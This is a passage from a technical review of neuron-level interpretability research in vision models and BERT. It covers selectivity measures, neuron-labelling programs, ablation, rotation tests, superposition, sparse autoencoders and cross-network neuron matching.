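The top examples also depend on which collection one searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much this can matter in a language model. BERT turns a sentence into 768 numbers, each of which they treated as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron.

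Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked what particular songs meant. In Wikipedia passages, they described dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they changed with the collection. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

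Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the resulting space. If one sentence activates a neuron strongly, its close neighbours often do too, so the ten sentences that activate a neuron most tend to share a subject, whatever the neuron represents. Arbitrary mixtures of neurons showed patterns just as often, in 27 of 33 sets.

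Some meanings did hold across collections. The team sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. In each collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 2% passed in all four collections, compared with almost none expected by chance. But the words that passed most often included "can", "is" and "she", which a reader would be unlikely to notice in a list of ten sentences.

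This study covers one language model, and the team left images to future work. The same thing could easily happen in vision networks, which also give similar images similar activations. This may explain why DINOv2's closest match to CLIP's Brazil feature had lamps in its top ImageNet photographs. ImageNet has no class for Brazil, so searching only ImageNet could mislabel a feature that a network learned from the wider web. The same search would probably work better for a network trained on ImageNet's classes.

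### How selective are "object detectors"?

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported reliable object detectors in a network trained only on scene labels. Raters looked at the 60 images that most activated each neuron, and the neuron counted as a detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same thing.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked how such neurons respond to all the other images. They recorded the activations of about 5,200 neurons in AlexNet's last three hidden layers for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

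For neuron 1199 in the layer fc6, 59 of the top 60 photographs show Monarch butterflies. It easily passes the 75% test. But there are 1,241 Monarchs among the photographs, so the top 60 include less than 5% of them, and 72 Monarchs don't activate the neuron at all. A lower threshold catches more Monarchs and many more other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness:

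informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of Monarch images above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other images below it. Informedness is 0 for a neuron that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect detector. Neuron 1199 scored 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its threshold did not show Monarchs.

This is less bad than it sounds, because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. If a neuron responded to every Monarch and to just 5% of the other images, 97% of its responses would still be to other images. Neuron 1199 separates Monarchs from most other images quite well, but an image that activates it is still very unlikely to show a Monarch.

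Another common measure of selectivity compares averages:

selectivity = (μ_in − μ_out) / (μ_in + μ_out)

Here μ_in is the neuron's average activation on images of one class, and μ_out is its average on all other images. Neuron 1199 scores 0.92, so its average for Monarchs is 24 times its average for everything else. Its activations on the two groups can still overlap a lot, because hundreds of thousands of zeros lower the second average.

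The number of neurons that count as selective depends heavily on the measure. Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 neurons in the layer fc7. By the measure that compares averages, 1,487 scored above 0.9. Only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 images from one class. None responded more strongly to every image of a class than to any image outside it. The neuron that came closest, again for Monarchs, responded more strongly to some non-Monarch image than to 92% of the Monarchs.

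The measure that compares averages could also distort a comparison of training methods. Suppose a neuron averages 24 on Monarchs and 1 on other images, for a score of 0.92. If we add 5 to every activation, the gap between the groups stays the same but the score drops to 0.66. In You's results, the contrastive network had more neurons active at once than the supervised one. This alone could make its neurons look less selective.

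Gale and colleagues also showed people 100 constructed images for each of many neurons and asked whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of the participants said yes for 59% of the neurons in the output layer, but for only 4% in the last convolutional layer. Even for that 4%, the object people named matched the neuron's top photograph only about a third of the time. In one case, people saw dogs and the top photograph was of a retriever, but the neuron's average activation was highest for the class "monitor".

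They then examined the three neurons with Network Dissection's highest scores for "bus", from two GoogLeNets and a VGG-16. None passed the 75% test, and one scored zero. This evidence is weaker than the butterfly case because ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so a street scene with a bus may count as a mistake if it is labelled as something else. Network Dissection checks the labelled pixels and would count the bus as correct.

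The paper concludes that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but acknowledges that this depends on how the term is defined. Under one standard it suggests, a detector should respond to most images of its object, and most of the images it responds to should show that object. This standard is close to the ordinary meaning of "detector" and much stricter than Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04.

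### Three labels for one neuron

Several newer programs label neurons without anyone outlining objects in images. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to find the word that best matches a neuron's top images. INVERT takes a collection of labelled images and picks the label that best separates strong activations from weak ones. LINE (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guess what the neuron responds to. An image generator makes five pictures of each guess, and LINE records the neuron's average activation on them, which the language model uses to make its next guess. After ten rounds and one attempt at a summary, LINE keeps the guess with the highest average.

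The programs often disagree. The table shows the labels they gave to five neurons, three from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels and two from DINOv3. The number after each label is its AUC score.

| Neuron | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 153 | street sign (0.99) | lamps (0.94) | aircraft (0.97) |
| ResNet-50, 1703 | terrapin (0.99) | python (0.99) | turtle (0.99) |
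| ResNet-50, 1277 | geyser (0.99) | fountains (0.99) | pot (0.52) |
| DINOv3, 64 | hen (0.96) | chicken (0.95) | leporid (0.84) |
| DINOv3, 446 | hare (0.99) | rental (0.63) | leporid (0.97) |

Some of these disagreements are only about wording. A terrapin is a turtle, and leporids are the family of rabbits and hares. The programs also choose from different vocabularies, since CLIP-Dissect used the 20,000 most common English words and INVERT used ImageNet's class names. But wording doesn't explain the disagreement between "street sign" and "aircraft", and both of those labels have excellent scores.

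To calculate the AUC (area under the curve), an image generator draws pictures of the label. The experimenter compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs:

AUC = P(activation on a picture of the label > activation on a control photograph)

The score is the share of all such pairs in which the picture of the label activates the neuron more strongly than the control photograph does. It is 0.5 if the label has nothing to do with the neuron, and 1 if the picture of the label activates it more strongly in every pair.

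A high AUC shows that the neuron responds to the label more than to most things, but it may respond to other things too. If neuron 1703 responds to turtles and snakes alike, "terrapin", "turtle" and "python" can all score 0.99. LINE's own results suggest that it does, since the second-ranked label for the neuron was "boa constrictor", with an average activation of 2.82 against 2.85 for "terrapin". For neuron 153, the second-ranked label was "table lamp", at 2.93 against 2.98 for "street sign".

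Even a score of 0.99 allows many exceptions. If the control set is ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, then on average 500 of them (1%) activate the neuron more strongly than a picture of the label does. That is ten times the number of photographs the set contains for each ImageNet class, which is 50.

The score also penalizes labels that are too broad but not labels that are too narrow. For example, a neuron that responds only to turtles might be labeled "reptile". If a fifth of the generated pictures show turtles and the rest activate the neuron no more than the control photographs do, the AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The label "terrapin" would lose no points for a neuron that responds to all reptiles.

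Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating neuron explanations*, proposed sanity checks for scores of this kind. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC fails some of them, so they added a test that uses the neuron's full range of activations. They use SigLIP to rate how well the label matches each photograph in a dataset, then calculate the correlation between these ratings and the neuron's activations.

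The labels do much worse on this test. LINE's average AUC is 0.95, but its average correlation is only 0.047, and CLIP-Dissect and INVERT both average 0.024. A correlation of 0.047 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activation. Even perfect labels would not reach 1, because SigLIP makes mistakes and much of the variation is between photographs that don't show the concept at all. Still, LINE's rounds of guessing raised the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. Joining LINE's top three labels into one raised the correlation to 0.072, which suggests single labels leave out part of what the neurons respond to.

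LINE has its own version of the selection error because it searches for the highest average activation. For one neuron in a network trained on scenes, the best label at the start was "pool table", followed by "dumbbell". LINE then found "weightlifting", which scored much higher, and returned it as the final label. That label leaves out the neuron's response to pool tables, which may be just as much a part of what the neuron does.

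Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs. The activation of a "volcano" neuron fell to nearly zero when the volcano was removed. This is good evidence that the volcano caused the response in that photograph, and a list of top images can't provide it. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or changed something else as well, so a person has to check the results.

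The choice of labelling program can affect which network looks more interpretable. The study includes two transformers of the same design, one supervised with ImageNet labels and the other DINOv3. With CLIP-Dissect, DINOv3 has the higher average AUC, at 0.76 against 0.74. With INVERT, the supervised network has the higher average, at 0.79 against 0.76, and with LINE both score 0.94. Each average covers 100 neurons, so the first two differences have a margin of error of about 0.03. These results do not justify ranking either network above the other, but someone who used only CLIP-Dissect or only INVERT and ignored the margin could conclude that one was more interpretable.

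### Does the network use the neuron?

Even a perfect label would describe only what the neuron responds to. Researchers can ablate the neuron to test whether the network uses that response.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues measured neurons' selectivity by comparing averages. Gale and colleagues report that the highly selective neurons in that study were not especially important to the networks' performance. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying such neurons, or images constructed to activate them, may be misleading.

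A second ablation study from 2018, by Zhou and colleagues of the Network Dissection team, seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to Gale and colleagues, it found that removing the most selective neurons tended to harm recognition of the matching category more than recognition of other categories.

The two results are compatible. Suppose ablating a Monarch neuron reduced a network's accuracy on Monarchs to zero and changed nothing else. Monarchs are one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the neuron would look unimportant by that measure. Ablating an edge neuron might cause a larger drop, because every class involves edges.

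Another problem is that the selectivity measure Morcos and colleagues used gives high scores to many neurons that are poor detectors by stricter standards. Their result therefore doesn't show that a truly selective neuron would be unimportant. Gale and colleagues found no truly selective neurons in AlexNet, so it is hard to test there whether such neurons matter.

Ablating one neuron can also understate its role if others carry the same information. Imagine a network that answers "dog" when the activations of two neurons add up to more than 4, and suppose that each neuron has an activation of 5 for a typical dog:

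| Neurons left in place | Sum for a dog | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | dog |
| Only A | 5 | dog |
| Only B | 5 | dog |
| Neither | 0 | not dog |

Ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the answer depends entirely on the pair. To detect this, the experimenter would have to ablate neurons in groups, and the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and more than 2.7 million groups of three.

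This matters for comparisons because training methods may differ in how much their networks duplicate information. If a supervised network had one neuron for dogs and a self-supervised network had five near-copies, ablating one neuron at a time would make dog neurons look important only in the supervised network. In the earlier experiment, the network trained without dropout had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, which suggests that training details affect how a network divides computation among its neurons.

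Another approach is to train networks to have more selective or less selective neurons and compare their performance. If a network does just as well with less selective neurons, it doesn't need selectivity for the task. Leavitt and Morcos studied the causal impact of selectivity in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). Gale and colleagues place them among researchers who emphasize that networks spread their representations over many neurons.

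### Ten neurons in CLIP

In a master's thesis, Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, combined several of these tests. He studied ten neurons in the last convolutional block of RN50x4, the CLIP model that Goh and colleagues had examined most closely, and gave each neuron four scores between 0 and 1:

- Selectivity is close to an AUC, and measures how well the activations separate images of the concept from other images.
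- Causal effect measures how far CLIP's output moves when the experimenter sets the neuron's activation to zero or doubles it.
- Robustness measures how well the activation holds up when noise, shuffled image pieces or an adversarial attack alters an image that people still recognize.
- Human recognition is the share of strongly activating images, including constructed ones, in which people recognize the concept.

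The composite score is the average of all four. This table shows five of the ten neurons:

| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal effect | Robustness | Human recognition | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 | 0.507 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
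| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

Selectivity was almost identical across the ten neurons, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002, compared with 0.07 for the composite. Selectivity alone doesn't distinguish the fire neuron from the puppy neuron, even though the puppy neuron's activation changed drastically when the images were altered and people recognized puppies in only 20% of its images.

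The causal scores show most clearly that how selectively a neuron responds to a concept doesn't determine how much it affects the model's output. Bocini measured the change in CLIP's output as a fraction of its original length, then compressed the result to between 0 and 1. Reversing the compression gives an average change of about 9% for the mushroom neuron and 37% for the fashion model neuron. The fashion model neuron therefore changes the output about four times as much, although both neurons have perfect selectivity.

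However, the test doesn't show which way the output moved. A neuron could have a large effect on CLIP's output without making CLIP any better at recognizing fashion models. To find out, one would have to check whether CLIP still matched the image to the right caption after the ablation. The thesis also gives no causal scores for neurons with low selectivity, so it can't show whether selective neurons matter more than less selective ones.

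Bocini chose neurons that were already known or expected to be highly selective, which makes their near-perfect selectivity less surprising. A random sample from the layer's 2,560 neurons would probably vary much more in selectivity. Most of the composite's variation comes from human recognition, which partly depends on the pictures and the scoring. Participants typed two words for each image, and someone who typed "dog" for a puppy was marked correct only if the scoring rules accepted that answer.

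Bocini also tested whether the other three scores could predict human recognition. The thesis reports a rank correlation of 0.33, which is not statistically significant with ten neurons (p = 0.347), but the scores in its table give a correlation of only about 0.09. The thesis gives good examples of equally selective neurons that differ in other ways, but ten hand-picked neurons from one network are too few to establish that the composite measures interpretability.

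## Is the single neuron the right thing to compare?

Researchers who count, label or ablate neurons assume that the neuron is a natural unit of the network. But a layer's activations are a list of numbers, and an experimenter could just as easily study a weighted sum of them, such as 0.3 times the first neuron's activation minus 0.8 times the second's. Each set of weights defines a direction in the layer's activation space. A single neuron corresponds to the direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

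Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that single neurons are not special directions in a layer's activation space. They compared the images that most activated single neurons with the images that had the highest values along random directions. Judging by eye, they found the second group as meaningful as the first. If they were right, a neuron labelled "dog fur" would deserve no more attention than a random combination of neurons.

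### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested this claim with Network Dissection. They used the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which has 256 neurons, and replaced its activations f(x) with Qf(x), where Q is a random rotation. The rotation makes each new "neuron" a weighted mixture of all the old ones, without changing the lengths of activation vectors or the angles between them.

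Multiplying by the transpose of Q undoes the rotation. If g stands for the rest of the network, then

g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

so a network that applies Qᵀ before continuing gives exactly the same output as the original for every image.

Two neurons are enough to see what happens. Suppose one responds to wheels and the other to grass, and we rotate them like this:

- new neuron 1 = 0.8 × wheels + 0.6 × grass
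- new neuron 2 = −0.6 × wheels + 0.8 × grass

Suppose also that a neuron in the next layer computes 2 × wheels + 1 × grass. Changing its weights to 2.2 for new neuron 1 and −0.4 for new neuron 2 compensates for the rotation.

| Photograph | Wheels | Grass | New neuron 1 | New neuron 2 | Next layer, before | Next layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a street | 10 | 0 | 8 | −6 | 20 | 20 |
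| Empty meadow | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Tractor in a field | 10 | 10 | 14 | 2 | 30 | 30 |

The next layer receives the same totals, but no single neuron detects wheels any more. New neuron 1 responds to both cars and meadows, and new neuron 2 responds to grass mainly when there are no wheels.

In the real network, the rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Smaller rotations in the same direction reduced it by less. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and the count fell in both.

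They then checked that a network can learn from a rotated layer as easily as from an ordinary one. They froze an AlexNet's convolutional layers, gave the later layers new random weights, and retrained them with and without a rotation in between. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without.

These results contradict Szegedy's claim, at least for this architecture. If all directions were equally meaningful, a random rotation would have replaced one set of concepts with another of about the same size. The two teams probably disagree because they judged directions differently. Szegedy's team relied on top images, which can look coherent even for arbitrary directions, as the study of BERT found. Zhou and colleagues also found that the top images for some random mixtures looked very consistent. One of these mixtures seemed to represent heads, but it matched heads less well over the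 whole dataset.

### Why neurons might be special

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, note that researchers usually attribute interpretable neurons to the network's nonlinear functions. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero in each neuron separately. In the example above, it would turn the car's rotated activations from (8, −6) into (8, 0), and the next layer could not recover the −6. ReLU therefore treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions, which creates an incentive during training to align features with those axes.

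This reason doesn't apply equally to every list of numbers in a network. In a transformer, the 3,072 entries in the middle of a feed-forward layer pass through such a function one by one, but the 768 numbers that represent a patch between blocks do not. This may partly explain why Ghiasi and colleagues got recognizable pictures from the feed-forward entries and noise from entries inside the attention layers.

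There is even less reason to expect CLIP's final output to favour particular axes. Its training loss depends on the similarity between an image's vector and a caption's vector, and applying the same rotation to both leaves every similarity unchanged. A neuron-by-neuron comparison of CLIP's output with a supervised network's output could therefore find a difference unrelated to the information they encode.

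### Has a low-scoring network learned less?

The rotation test shows that the number of detectors can fall by 80% while the network's output stays the same. Linear probing wouldn't reveal the change either, because a probe with weights Qw on the rotated layer gives the same scores as a probe with weights w on the original.

When a training method produces few detectors, its networks may have learned less about the concepts or spread them over more neurons. A count alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a probe for each concept without a detector could.

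The first explanation is probably at least partly right for the self-supervised networks of 2017, because linear probes also did worse on them. The second is more plausible for SimCLR, because SimCLR matched very few concepts but performs well on other tests.

Examining neurons one at a time can easily mislead, even in a network small enough to check by hand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example in which the individual hidden neurons don't correspond to the network's inputs. After a change of axes, the first and second hidden dimensions equal the first and second inputs, respectively. The paper calls the negative conclusion drawn from the original neurons spurious because the choice of axes was arbitrary.

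### Three features in two neurons

A rotation mixes features but leaves as many directions as there were neurons. Superposition goes further, because the network stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents wheels, fur and text as three directions at equal angles:

| Image shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Fur | −0.87 | 0.5 |
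| Text | 0 | −1 |

The next layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row and adding the products. For an image of wheels, this gives 1 for wheels and −0.5 for both fur and text. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the output is correct for all three features.

The system fails when features occur together. A fur-covered wheel gives activations of (0, 1), and the next layer reads wheels and fur at half strength. If text appears as well, the activations cancel out and the next layer reads nothing. But if each feature is independently present in one image in 100, only about 1% of the images with any of them contain more than one, so the network gains a third feature and these errors are rare.

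Labelling these neurons by their top-activating images would give a poor account of the layer. Neuron 2 would look polysemantic because it responds equally to wheels and fur. Text would seem to be missing from the layer because it isn't among either neuron's top images, although the next layer detects it accurately.

Features can also share neurons when a network represents something by combining meaningful parts, such as "red" and "square" for a red square. Anthropic calls this composition and distinguishes it from superposition. CLIP's representation of "bored" as roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy" looks like composition. No single neuron stands for boredom, but each neuron involved still has a clear meaning.

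### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the feature directions from the activations alone. It takes a layer's activations h and computes a longer list of numbers z, one for each feature in its dictionary. It then uses z to rebuild the activations:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E, D, b and c are weights that the autoencoder learns. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and the corresponding number in z is how active the feature is. In a common version, training minimizes this loss, averaged over many images or patches:

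loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The columns of D have a fixed length because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the columns long and the activities tiny.

The penalty favours the right directions in the example with wheels, fur and text. If the dictionary contains the wheel direction, an activity of 1 rebuilds the wheel image exactly. If it contains only the directions of the two neurons, the same image needs activities of 0.87 and 0.5, which add up to 1.37. The three-feature dictionary therefore has a lower loss, even though the autoencoder is trained without any information about what the features are.

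This also deals with the rotation problem. If someone rotates the layer, a dictionary whose directions rotate with it has the same loss, so the autoencoder can find the same features as before. Network Dissection would find far fewer detectors after the same rotation.

### When neurons hide a difference between models

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether the choice between neurons and learned directions affects a comparison. They ran three online experiments with 481 people, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet.

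They found their directions by non-negative matrix factorization, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a table of activations A, with one row per image and one column per neuron:

A ≈ ZDᵀ

D holds the directions, Z holds how active each direction is for each image, and neither contains negative numbers. For each of 80 neurons per network, the team collected the 300 images that activated the neuron most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

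Participants did the same task as Borowski's, using photographs, for either neurons or learned directions. In the first experiment, they could sometimes choose correctly just by noticing that one set of example images showed monkeys and the other didn't. The later experiments used contrasting images from the same or related ImageNet categories, with these results:

| Network | Correct with neurons (%) | Correct with learned directions (%) |
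|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG-16 | 77.1 | 81.5 |

The networks did not differ significantly when compared by neurons. With learned directions, the ResNet was ahead by 3.6 points (p = 0.016). That p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03, so the lead is not very secure. There is stronger evidence that the ResNet gained more than the VGG from the switch to learned directions. The ResNet gained 8.9 points and the VGG 4.4, a difference larger than the study's margins of error would easily explain.

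Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition, and they measured how closely each direction d lines up with a single neuron:

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of neurons, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's weights, and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a layer of four neurons, a direction that uses only one neuron scores 1, one that uses two equally scores 0.59, and one that uses all four equally scores 0. The average score was 0.40 for the ResNet and 0.45 for the VGG.

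The ResNet's directions are therefore more spread out, but this doesn't show that it stores more features than it has neurons, because a simple rotation would also lower the alignment. Either way, individual neurons would be a poor basis for comparing models.

The team also checked whether the learned directions affect the network's output or only produce patterns that look better to people. They measured how sensitive the output is to each direction and found it about as sensitive to the learned directions as to the neurons in the ResNet, and slightly more so in the VGG.

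The study covers only two networks, and they differ in architecture rather than training method. Each set of directions was also learned from the images that most activate one neuron, so the study doesn't compare complete dictionaries of two layers. Still, it gives a measured example of a difference that appears in one set of directions but not in another, and the cause isn't specific to architecture.

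Klindt and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about a single network. They scored each neuron in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 by the similarity of the five images that activated it most, using another vision network to measure similarity. They then clustered the layer's activations with k-means and scored each cluster's direction in the same way. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons.

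They also added up the activations of every pair of neurons. Most sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, but a sizable fraction scored higher, and neurons that were already easy to interpret gained least. One would expect this if some features have their own neuron and others are spread over several.

K-means groups images that produce similar activations in the network, so the top images for a cluster are likely to resemble each other whatever the network has learned. The gap between clusters and neurons existed even in untrained networks. A high score for cluster directions is therefore weak evidence about the effects of training.

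### A new set of choices

Replacing neurons with learned directions removes one arbitrary choice but introduces others. Everyone who downloads a network gets the same neurons, but the dictionary of directions they learn from it depends on the method, its settings and the images they use.

The penalty λ is a simple example. Suppose an image contains a single feature of strength s, and the dictionary has the right direction for it. The loss is then lowest when the feature's activity is

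z = s − λ/2

or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activity of 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.08 disappears. If two networks have activations of different sizes, the same λ will remove more features from the one with the smaller activations. The comparison then depends on how the experimenter rescales the activations.

The features also depend on the dictionary's size. A dictionary with two entries can't represent wheels, fur and text separately, while a much larger one may split wheels into car wheels and bicycle wheels. Stevens and colleagues gave CLIP and DINOv2 dictionaries of the same size, so the equal totals don't measure how many features each network has.

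The images affect the result too, because an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature that rarely appears in its training images. Even with the same images and settings, training from different random weights can produce a different dictionary, since the loss can have many solutions of similar quality. If a feature appears in CLIP's dictionary but not in DINOv2's, one should check whether it reappears in a second CLIP dictionary before attributing the difference to the models.

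Colin and colleagues chose matrix factorization partly because they consider it more stable than sparse autoencoders, which they describe as sensitive to their settings. But matrix factorization requires activations that are never negative, which rules out many transformer layers, and its results depend on how the activations are rotated. The choice of method can also change how interpretable the same network looks. In Klindt's study, the k-means directions scored higher than those from a sparse autoencoder, at −0.0159 against −0.0188 on the study's arbitrary scale.

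None of this makes neurons the better choice. A neuron's definition is stable, but its relation to the features may differ between networks. An experimenter can at least repeat the dictionary learning with other sizes and starting weights and check which findings hold.

### Do two networks learn the same neurons?

Another approach matches the parts of two networks directly, without naming any concepts. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-based networks on the same images and labels but with different random starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy.

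For each neuron in one network, they looked for the neuron in the same layer of another whose activations were most strongly correlated with it. This table shows the share of neurons for which no correlation exceeded 0.5:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share without a partner |
|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 17% |
| Second | 256 | 37% |
| Third | 384 | 63% |
| Fourth | 384 | 92% |
| Fifth | 256 | 75% |

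A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient cut-off, since it means that one neuron accounts for only a quarter of the other's variation. Yet three quarters of the neurons in the last convolutional layer had no match, although the networks differed only in their random starting weights. A neuron in a supervised network may have no counterpart in a self-supervised one, but this would often happen between two supervised networks too.

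The number of detectors seems much more stable than the individual neurons, judging by the three AlexNets that Zhou and colleagues trained. Comparing the total number of detectors in a layer is therefore safer than comparing particular neurons, provided that features align with neurons to the same degree in each network.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons in different networks cover the same set of directions but divide it up differently. One network might use six neurons for faces and another five. In the third to fifth layers, even sums without a penalty predicted poorly, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. The result is therefore weakest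 in the layers that researchers usually dissect.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reports a more pessimistic result. It looked for small groups of neurons in one network that match small groups in another and found almost none, even in layers close to the input or output. Whole layers near the output were similar across networks, which the paper attributes to the networks' shared task.

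### Neurons that many models share

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for matches between networks with very different training, including a supervised ResNet-50, two DINO networks, MAE, CLIP and three image generators. The search covered all layers because the same concept may appear at different depths in different networks. Two neurons matched if each was among the other's five most strongly correlated neurons. To find concepts shared by several networks, the method matched each network to the same image generator.

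A given set of images and models typically yielded around 50 shared concepts. For tench, a kind of fish, the image generator produced pictures of people holding one. The shared concepts included the person's head and hand, the shirt and the fish, but also outlines, shading and skin tone. Several of these would have been hard to find with a fixed list of object names.

These matches are good evidence that networks can develop similar neurons whether or not they are trained with labels. But matches for 50 concepts would cover only a tiny share of each network, even with several neurons per concept, because a 12-layer transformer of the kind used has about 37,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers (12 × 3,072). Other images might reveal other matches.

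The share also depends on the size of the networks. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons in vision models of up to about 5 billion parameters, including versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, a masked autoencoder. They required each neuron to be the other's single best match, and compared each model with an image generator of similar size. The number of matches R followed

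R = c × N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. When N grows from 40,000 to 600,000, which is roughly the range they studied, the number of matches grows by a factor of four to seven. But the number of neurons grows by a factor of 15, so the share with a match falls to between 26% and 44% of what it was. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend, which suggests that the matches reflect learning.

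Dravid and colleagues attribute the pattern to superposition. Features that reduce the training loss a lot get their own neurons, and these features tend to be the same across independently trained networks. Less important features share neurons in combinations that differ from network to network. As the theory predicts, the matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the unmatched ones remained less selective.

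If this is right, comparing only matched neurons would mostly cover the clearest features and miss much of what distinguishes the models. If one model is much larger, size alone could explain a difference in their shares of interpretable neurons.

The obvious next step is to match features instead of neurons. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues proposed one way to do this in *Universal sparse autoencoders* (2025), in which several models share a single dictionary. Each feature has the same place in the dictionary for every model, so there is no need to match features afterwards. But training one autoencoder on several models favors the features they share. Finding out what only one model has learned would also require examining the activations that the shared dictionary fails to reconstruct.

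## Are some models' features easier for people to understand?

Matching neurons or features across networks shows what the networks have in common, but not whether people can understand those neurons or features. Several experiments test this by showing people what a neuron or feature responds to and asking them to predict how it will respond to a new image. The network's score is people's average accuracy over many neurons.

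### Nine networks, one task

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel scored nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using the task from Borowski's study. In this task, people see examples that activate a neuron strongly and weakly, then pick which of two new photographs activates it more.

The smallest network was GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were CLIP models trained on 400 million captioned web images, and one was trained to resist adversarial examples. The rest were ordinary supervised classifiers, and none of the networks was self-supervised. The team picked 84 neurons at random from each network, and 30 people judged each neuron. About 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

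When the examples were photographs, people scored around 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. People scored lower on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no visible relation to how well people understood their neurons. When the examples were constructed images, people seemed to do worse on the more accurate networks.

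The team chose its sample size to detect differences of 10 percentage points, the smallest it thought mattered in practice. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but it could easily have missed a benefit of two or three points.

Averaging over layers may also have hidden differences between models. In the two CLIP models, people understood later layers better than earlier ones, with rank correlations between depth and accuracy of 0.39 and 0.64. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed much weaker trends. Comparing only the last layers could therefore favour CLIP more than comparing whole networks does.

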